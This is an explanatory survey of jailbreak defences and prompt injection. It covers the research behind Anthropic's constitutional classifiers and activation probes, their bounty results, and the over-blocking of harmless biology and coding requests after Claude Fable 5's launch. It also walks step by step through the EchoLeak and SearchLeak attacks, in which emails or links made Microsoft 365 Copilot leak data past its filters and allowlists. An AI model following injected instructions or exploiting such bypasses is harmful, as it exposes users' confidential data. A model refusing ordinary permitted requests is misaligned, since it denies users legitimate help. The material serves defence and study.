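Anthropic already trains its models to refuse such questions, but safety training has weaknesses that more of the same training may not remove. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed and tested the two explanations mentioned earlier, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

An attacker can make a model's objectives compete by adding a harmless-looking instruction that is hard to follow while refusing. Once an answer has begun cooperatively, a refusal is unlikely, because ordinary text rarely reverses like that. This fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing two attacks with near-copies that lacked the element meant to discourage refusal. One attack worked on 22% of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, and its near-copy on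 6%. The other worked on 25%, and its near-copy on 0%.

Mismatched generalisation happens when a request takes a form that the safety training never covered, and the best evidence for it comes from comparing two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests in one disguised form, so it gave almost no harmful answers to them. The more capable GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third.

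The researchers used 32 harmful requests, many of them from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of these when they were sent unaltered, and Claude v1.3 answered none. With the best combination of techniques, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude 84%. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model. Claude v1.3 refused every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It even refused a harmless request presented that way, but other techniques still worked on it.

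Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the explanations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists when each is used alone.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve either problem. The conflict between objectives is part of the training method, which penalises a model for moving too far from the text predictor it started as. Each new ability also gives attackers another form of request that the safety training has to cover. They concluded that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a simpler filter may miss a request that the model can interpret. Running a second model of the same size on every exchange could roughly double the cost, and Anthropic's later work is largely an effort to approach the same standard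 more cheaply.

### From a written policy to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first system, which starts from a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed half of the list is essential because, without it, a classifier could easily learn to treat any mention of chemistry as dangerous.

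The guard models in the previous section read the policy each time they check a text. Anthropic uses its constitution earlier, to produce training examples. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes questions in every category and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of attack techniques. To reduce false alarms, it adds harmless questions collected from contractors.

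This variety is meant to address mismatched generalisation by training the classifier on forbidden content in many forms that ordinary safety training might leave out. The training data still lacks forms that no person or model came up with. When Anthropic finds a new kind of threat, it can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt and outputs its classification as the next token. It also learns to block prompts that ask for an encoded answer, since such an answer might be unreadable without the prompt.

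The output classifier reads only the answer. Because Claude's users see the answer while the model is still writing it, this classifier gives a new score after every token, and the software stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. Suppose an answer has tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$ and a label $y$, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{BCE}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big)$$

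BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is small for a confident correct prediction and very large for a confident wrong one. The sum applies it after every token, so the classifier learns to predict early in an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, with weight $\lambda$, maintains the classifier's ability to predict text. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each score with the highest score so far, because in real use a single high score ends the answer.

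### Two months of attacks, then a public test

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them. In a simplified model, the researchers assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting one every time is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This is why one leaked answer is much less serious than a method that works every time. The 0.6% figure is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent or equally hard, and attackers can try again.

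To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). A language model graded each answer against a list of points drawn from an unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half of the unguarded model's detail to pass. When an answer needed a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got six answers across all attempts.

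The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past.

One report did look like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on an error in the surrounding software that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading with very long answers that mentioned enough of the listed points to pass. Sharma and colleagues believe that these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

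The researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to see what each part of the defence contributed. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that they no longer asked for anything harmful. Safety training alone reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

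Anthropic then made the system more practical by expanding the list of allowed content, adjusting the thresholds, and building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they guarded. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also tried prompting a general model as the judge, much as NeMo Guardrails does in its self-check rails. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run.

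The 0.38 points amount to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. They also come from a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the revised method to the wider constitution from the prototype test, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total, comparable to the effort in the prototype test.

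Anthropic points out that the demonstration made attacks easier in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could fix a weakness or investigate an account that kept triggering flags. Both points are reasonable, but the second assumes that Anthropic would notice the attack in time.

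### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the 2025 design. The input classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through a long, otherwise harmless text. The output classifier could miss an answer in disguised language because it was not given the prompt that explained the disguise.

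These disguises also tend to make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% when the researchers put the questions in the form of one such attack, and to 49% with another. This loss makes it harder for an attacker to get correct instructions, but the gap between the two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage.

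To close both gaps, the researchers introduced an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks the growing answer in batches of tokens with the prompt still in view. An odd-looking answer that seems innocent by itself is easier to recognise next to a request for disguised language. A request in scattered parts often becomes recognisable when the model puts the parts back together in its answer. The existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges, so the researchers didn't need a new training method. But the safeguards now cost about 50% more to run, because a model the size of Haiku replaced the smaller classifier that had read every answer.

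### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm only leads to another check.

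In their two-stage version, the small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$\frac{1}{3}+0.10\times 1\approx 0.43$$

The cascade thus uses about 43% as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that (0.33 of the 0.43). Even if it passed nothing on, the cascade would still use a third of the large classifier's compute, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that needed less. The two-stage version cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, partly because newer models and more efficient software had also reduced the compute needed to run the large classifier.

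A cascade can't catch more attacks than its small classifier catches alone, because the large classifier never receives the attacks that the small one lets through. If the small classifier caught 99% of attacks and the large one caught 95% of those, for example, the cascade would catch about 94%. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. The cascade also reduces mistaken refusals, because it refuses a harmless exchange only if both classifiers flag it.

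### A probe on the model's own activations

In the final 2026 system, the first stage is a linear probe, which costs almost nothing. As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The model has to compute these anyway in order to write its answer. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

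$$p(\text{harmful}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far, $\psi_t$ contains the activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 3 gives about 95%, and −3 gives about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

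Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label describes a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token. A dangerous exchange may begin with a page of ordinary chemistry. If training penalised the probe for scoring that page as harmless, it would learn to score ordinary chemistry as suspicious.

The researchers made two changes to prevent this. During training, they average the total over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm. They also give each position in the exchange a weight in the training penalty:

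$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged total at token $t$, and a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on fewer positions. In a harmful exchange, the positions the probe scores as most harmful get the most weight, and the innocent opening gets almost none. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight goes to the probe's highest-scoring false alarm, the error that would cut off a user's answer.

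The researchers compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. The probe stopped nearly as many attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless science questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

The final system uses that combination to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them. For these, the system computes

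$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the Haiku classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65, which still leans towards harmful.

The probe partly avoids the problem that Wei and colleagues saw in simple filters. It is far simpler than the model, but its input is the model's activations, so it may be able to use information the model has computed about a disguised request. Only someone who runs the model can install a probe, so the bank with the rented chatbot would have to rely on the AI company to install it.

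### Results of the 2026 tests

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version, this time with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
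|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

The evidence for better security is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the 2025 design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the exchange classifier's two could easily be luck. The final system has the lowest rate, but that is based on one vulnerability, when about two would be expected at the two-stage system's rate. Anthropic also changed the conditions for the two later tests, replacing half the questions, raising the maximum reward to $35,000 and giving participants sample questions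 with their grading lists. These changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the table understates the improvement.

The most serious attacks also became rarer. Four of the 13 attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and its creator reported spending 100 hours on it. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

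Participants in the bounty programme also failed to find a jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no equivalent expert result for the final system. The footnote deserves more weight than the differences between the last three rows of the table, because a government weapons programme would resemble those experts more than a bounty hunter. Other defences have also looked much weaker once researchers tested them with adaptive attackers.

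### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic measured the final system's flag rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it scored real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Out of ten million exchanges, the probe would pass about 550,000 to the Haiku classifier, and the system would refuse 5,000. The 2025 prototype would have refused 4.4 million.

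Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many flags were correct. As with the bank's chatbot, most were probably mistakes, because real attacks are rare. If, say, 100 of the ten million exchanges were real attempts to get help with such weapons and the system caught them all, 4,900 of the 5,000 refusals would still be mistakes.

The mistakes also wouldn't affect all users equally. Most people never ask Claude about toxins, but a pharmacist or a chemistry student may do so every day. Sharma and colleagues found that their revised classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic in general, and the probe's extra flags on harmless science questions suggest a similar pattern.

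Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but most of that drop did not come from the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. Their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version. The new design clearly achieved a similar refusal rate with a small fraction of the compute.

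### A narrow filter, tested mostly by its maker

None of these classifiers would block a customer's request to the bank's chatbot for a forged payslip, or flag an invoice that redirects a payment, because the constitution covers neither. Anthropic could write a constitution about fraud, but the system works partly because its subject is narrow. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a nerve agent, whereas a payroll clerk could ask for a sample payslip as easily as a forger could. A broader policy would contain many more borderline cases and would probably need a much higher flag rate for the same protection.

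The focus on universal jailbreaks also lowers the standard a little, because an attack that gets detailed answers to five of the eight questions doesn't count as a high-risk vulnerability. That makes sense for a weapon that takes dozens of steps, but less sense if one of the five answers supplies the step that a particular attacker lacked.

Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions, set the grading standard and paid the attackers. Cunningham and colleagues published their work at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, but peer reviewers don't normally attack the system themselves. To its credit, Anthropic published its failures, including the public jailbreak and the experts' success. Still, outsiders can't check the flag rate, because only Anthropic has the traffic.

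### The classifiers on Anthropic's models in 2026

Anthropic has since deployed this kind of cascade on Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe monitors the model's activations on every request and sends anything it flags as a cybersecurity risk for a further check.

The classifiers became much more visible with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a rival. When they flag a request, the software passes it to a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many exchanges. Still, users were far more likely to encounter these classifiers than the earlier ones.

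Because flagged requests go to a weaker model, a false alarm now gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic could therefore accept more false alarms to miss fewer jailbreaks, and it deliberately made the classifiers more sensitive. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

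Users still complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes how asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, although the same question worked normally soon afterwards. Researchers objected more strongly to another safeguard, which would have made answers worse for people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed within days to move those users openly to Opus 4.8 instead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A stopped session is a much bigger nuisance than one weak answer for someone who has left an agent working alone.

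Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The classifier had a wide safety margin, so it also flagged questions that were very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

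After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It announced the update in August 2026. Biology-related requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The constitution makes the classifier adjustable, as Sharma and colleagues intended, but this adjustment took several weeks, whereas a developer can change a rule in NeMo Guardrails in an afternoon.

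Anthropic had to tighten its cybersecurity safeguards after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit, meaning a way to attack one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 19 days. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

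Outsiders have done some testing of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. A bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and there are proofs that no filter can enforce every policy exactly. The company says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. At the launch, it announced that it would keep business customers' traffic for 30 days for this purpose.

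Later versions of Fable block fewer requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier, because Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The safeguards still block most biology research.

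Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable but without Fable's strict safeguards in those fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack might send the same question about a virus, and no classifier can tell them apart from the question alone, but the application process gives Anthropic a chance to find out who is asking.

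## EchoLeak: a prompt injection that passed several filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous subjects, but a prompt injection doesn't have to mention one. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. It had a flaw, called EchoLeak, that let an outsider get confidential information by sending an employee one email that looked like routine office mail. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and got past all three Microsoft controls that should have prevented the attack.

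### Instructions and data in one stream

Like the bank's chatbot, Copilot reads its instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model's computation stops it from following an instruction in the email.

Perez and Ribeiro described direct prompt injection in 2022. *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), credits them with identifying two types: goal hijacking, which makes the model do the attacker's task instead of the developer's, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, using hidden text in a web page to make a chatbot override its developer's rules.

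The name also dates from 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls naming the attack after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. SQL injection can be fixed by sending commands and data separately, and the comparison suggests that language models have an equivalent fix. Developers can scan for attacks, train the model to prefer its instructions, or mark which text is data, but all these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that language models don't make. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

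In the NCSC article, David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Like OWASP's Steve Wilson, he therefore wants developers to use ordinary software to limit what a tricked model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof. It leaves room for designs such as CaMeL, which enforce the separation in software around the model.

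### How one email could leak a company's secrets

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can add text to the material it searches by emailing an employee.

The outsider's email contained instructions but no malware, so ordinary mail security was unlikely to stop it. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email. Ravia (2025), in the discoverers' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that they made the email relevant to many common office subjects so that many questions would bring it up. The model then read the email alongside the company's documents and followed the email's instructions to put sensitive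 information into the web address of an image. When the browser requested the image to display Copilot's answer, the request carried the information to the outsider's server. "Zero-click" means that the employee did nothing unsafe, although they did have to use Copilot.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild.

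Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it affected a real product. It had no known victims. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on the discoverers' report, Willison (2025) notes that about a dozen products had already had similar leaks. According to Ravia, those earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious file or page, or let the attacker extract only very limited data. EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far.

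### What each control took for granted

Microsoft's first control was XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before the model read them. It depended on injections looking different from ordinary mail. The researchers wrote their email as though the instructions were for the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. Ravia thinks such an email is inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and says there is little realistic data for training a classifier to do it. More data would probably be of limited help, because office email consists largely of people telling each other what to do, and a classifier strict enough to stop this email might also stop a lot of legitimate ones.

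The second control removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, because a link's address can carry data. The filter recognised the usual way of writing a link, but the software that displayed the answer also accepted less common ways. The researchers could therefore get a link past the filter, though the attack worked only if the employee clicked it. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads without a click. This gap is much easier to fix than the classifier's mistake, because a developer can make both programs interpret the text by the same rules.

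The last control was the browser's list of sites from which the Copilot page could load images. The list had more than two dozen entries, most of them Microsoft's, and it blocked images on the attacker's own server. It was only safe if the approved sites did not forward requests elsewhere. The researchers found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, that would fetch an outside address on request, but the employee first had to accept an invitation. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser allowed the request to Teams, and a Microsoft server forwarded the data to the attacker.

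Copilot also normally cites the documents it uses, which might have led an employee to notice a strange email. But the model was already following the attacker's instructions, which could include one not to cite the email.

### Layers that an attacker can study one at a time

A series of controls gives much less protection if an attacker can see which control stopped each attempt. Suppose there are three controls, each lets through one attempt in ten, and their failures are independent. An attacker who has to get past all three at once, and learns nothing from a failed attempt, will need about 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can see which control stopped an attempt can find a way past the first, reuse it while working on the second, and then do the same for the third. That takes about ten attempts per control, or 30 altogether. For $k$ controls that each let through a share $p$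 of attempts, the average falls from $1/p^k$ to about $k/p$.

Aim Labs worked in this second way. Its first attack needed a click, a later one needed an accepted invitation, and the final one needed neither. An attacker with their own Copilot account could do the same without alerting the intended victim. Microsoft might notice the failed attempts, and David C recommends logging failed actions because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Once it does, though, it may work against every customer until Microsoft fixes the flaw.

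Reddy and Gujral conclude that only layered defences can contain such attacks. Layers help because the attacker needs every step to work. If the Teams service had refused to forward requests, for example, the attack would have required the employee to accept an invitation or click a link. But a fourth filter that an attacker can study like the other three may add only a few days' work. A single control that works regardless of the email's content is more useful.

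### The lethal trifecta

Willison offers a simple test for where such a control should go. An attacker can steal data through an AI system if the system combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out.

He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Copilot had all three because it could search the company's files, it read email from strangers, and its answers could make a browser request an image. Each is fairly harmless without the others. If Copilot had read only internal documents, for example, an outsider would have had no way to give it instructions.

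Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, because an assistant that can't read private files or outside messages loses much of its value. Besides obvious routes such as a tool for sending email, data can leave through a loaded image or a link that the user might click.

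Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He hopes a more precise name will lead to a more precise defence, as naming stack overflows helped engineers develop protection against them. Willison sees no need for the term, because models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. They also disagree about remedies. Ravia's company sells guardrails that it says detect scope violations, while Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep sending different emails until one gets through.

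The trifecta tests only for data theft. The bank's chatbot from the earlier example can look up balances, reads customers' invoices and might display outside images, so it could leak data in the same way as Copilot. Blocking the images would close that route, but a fraudster's invoice could still redirect a payment, because that requires only untrusted content and a tool that moves money.

### Which mitigations remove the path

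Reddy and Gujral propose many mitigations and say which steps of the attack each should stop. They worked from published accounts and ran no experiments. The table sorts the main proposals by whether an attacker could still extract data by rewording the injected prompt.

| Proposal | Does it remove the path? |
|---|---|
| Mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it | No, the model may obey it anyway |
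| Improve the input filter, or have a second model check for injections | No, a new wording may pass |
| Scan answers for passwords and personal data | No, the scanner may not recognise the data |
| Ask a person to approve risky actions | No, the person may approve |
| Keep outside email out of answers about internal matters | Yes, unless the employee asks to include it |
| Let the browser contact only approved sites that don't forward requests | Yes, for leaks through images |

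The proposals in the first four rows are still useful because they make attacks rarer. But Reddy and Gujral expect too much of human approval, which they rate as effective against almost every step. Willison describes a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An employee who has to approve every image or outside message would probably stop reading the requests too.

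Keeping outside email out of Copilot's context is more effective. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", although their summary table marks the measure as failing against a zero-click leak. The text is more convincing than the table, because an instruction that never enters the context can't influence the answer. Microsoft's repairs reportedly included an option of this kind. The NCSC article cites a more general rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Copilot would then lose access to internal files whenever it read a stranger's email. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but an employee could no longer ask Copilot whether a supplier's emailed offer fits the department's budget.

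Blocking the routes by which data could leave has fewer drawbacks. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits the network requests that could carry data out. An injection can still make an answer wrong, but stealing data through one should be much harder. Willison approves because fixed rules enforce the limit, rather than another model that an attacker could also fool. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode is for people at higher risk and removes some functions.

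Fixed rules can be wrong too. Willison also describes two cases in which software correctly enforced a list of approved sites, but the list included a site that an attacker could use. Salesforce's list included an address whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data there. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could also have an account. Companies have to keep checking their lists for such mistakes, but this is possible, unlike checking every possible wording of an email.

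### SearchLeak: the same product a year later

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that worked only in combination. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft site, so careful employees and link scanners had little reason to distrust it.

The first weakness was in Copilot's search page, which accepted search terms from a link. Microsoft had intended the terms for ordinary searches, but Copilot also followed instructions in them. It treated the attacker's text as the employee's own request, so marking outside content as untrusted wouldn't have helped.

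The second weakness was that Microsoft made dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers harmless only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so the browser had already requested the attacker's image by the time the safeguard ran. A check on streamed output has to finish before the browser receives the text. A similar timing error had let some text through after Anthropic's prototype classifier flagged an answer.

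The third was again the browser's list of approved sites. This time, the request was forwarded by a service belonging to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025. A year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, an approved site would still pass data on to an outsider. Checking every listed site for the same behaviour might have prevented SearchLeak.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10, and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and that nobody had exploited it. The attack could reach anything the victim could find through Copilot, such as emails containing login codes, meeting notes and salary files.

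Copilot had other leaks in 2026. In May, researchers reported that Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison explains that when the user opened those messages, external images in them could leak data. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another flaw that Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August. That attack also began with a specially made link.

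### Prompt injection in the wild

Researchers found EchoLeak and SearchLeak before any known attacker did. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied how often people plant injections outside research. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 known phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Using two search engines for internet-connected machines, they found more, for a total of 15,387. They sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and some had more than one.

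| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

About 80% of the injections in the archive came from the sites' own operators, many of whom were trying to keep AI companies from collecting their text. Most injections were also crude, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise affected pages. Compliance with the injections reached 8% for smaller models given the page as plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

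The 13 attempts at theft are a minimum. The survey searched for known phrases, so it would probably miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which avoided the usual signs of an injection and got past Microsoft's classifier. The survey also covered only the public web, whereas someone who wants a particular company's files would be more likely to send an email or a shared document.

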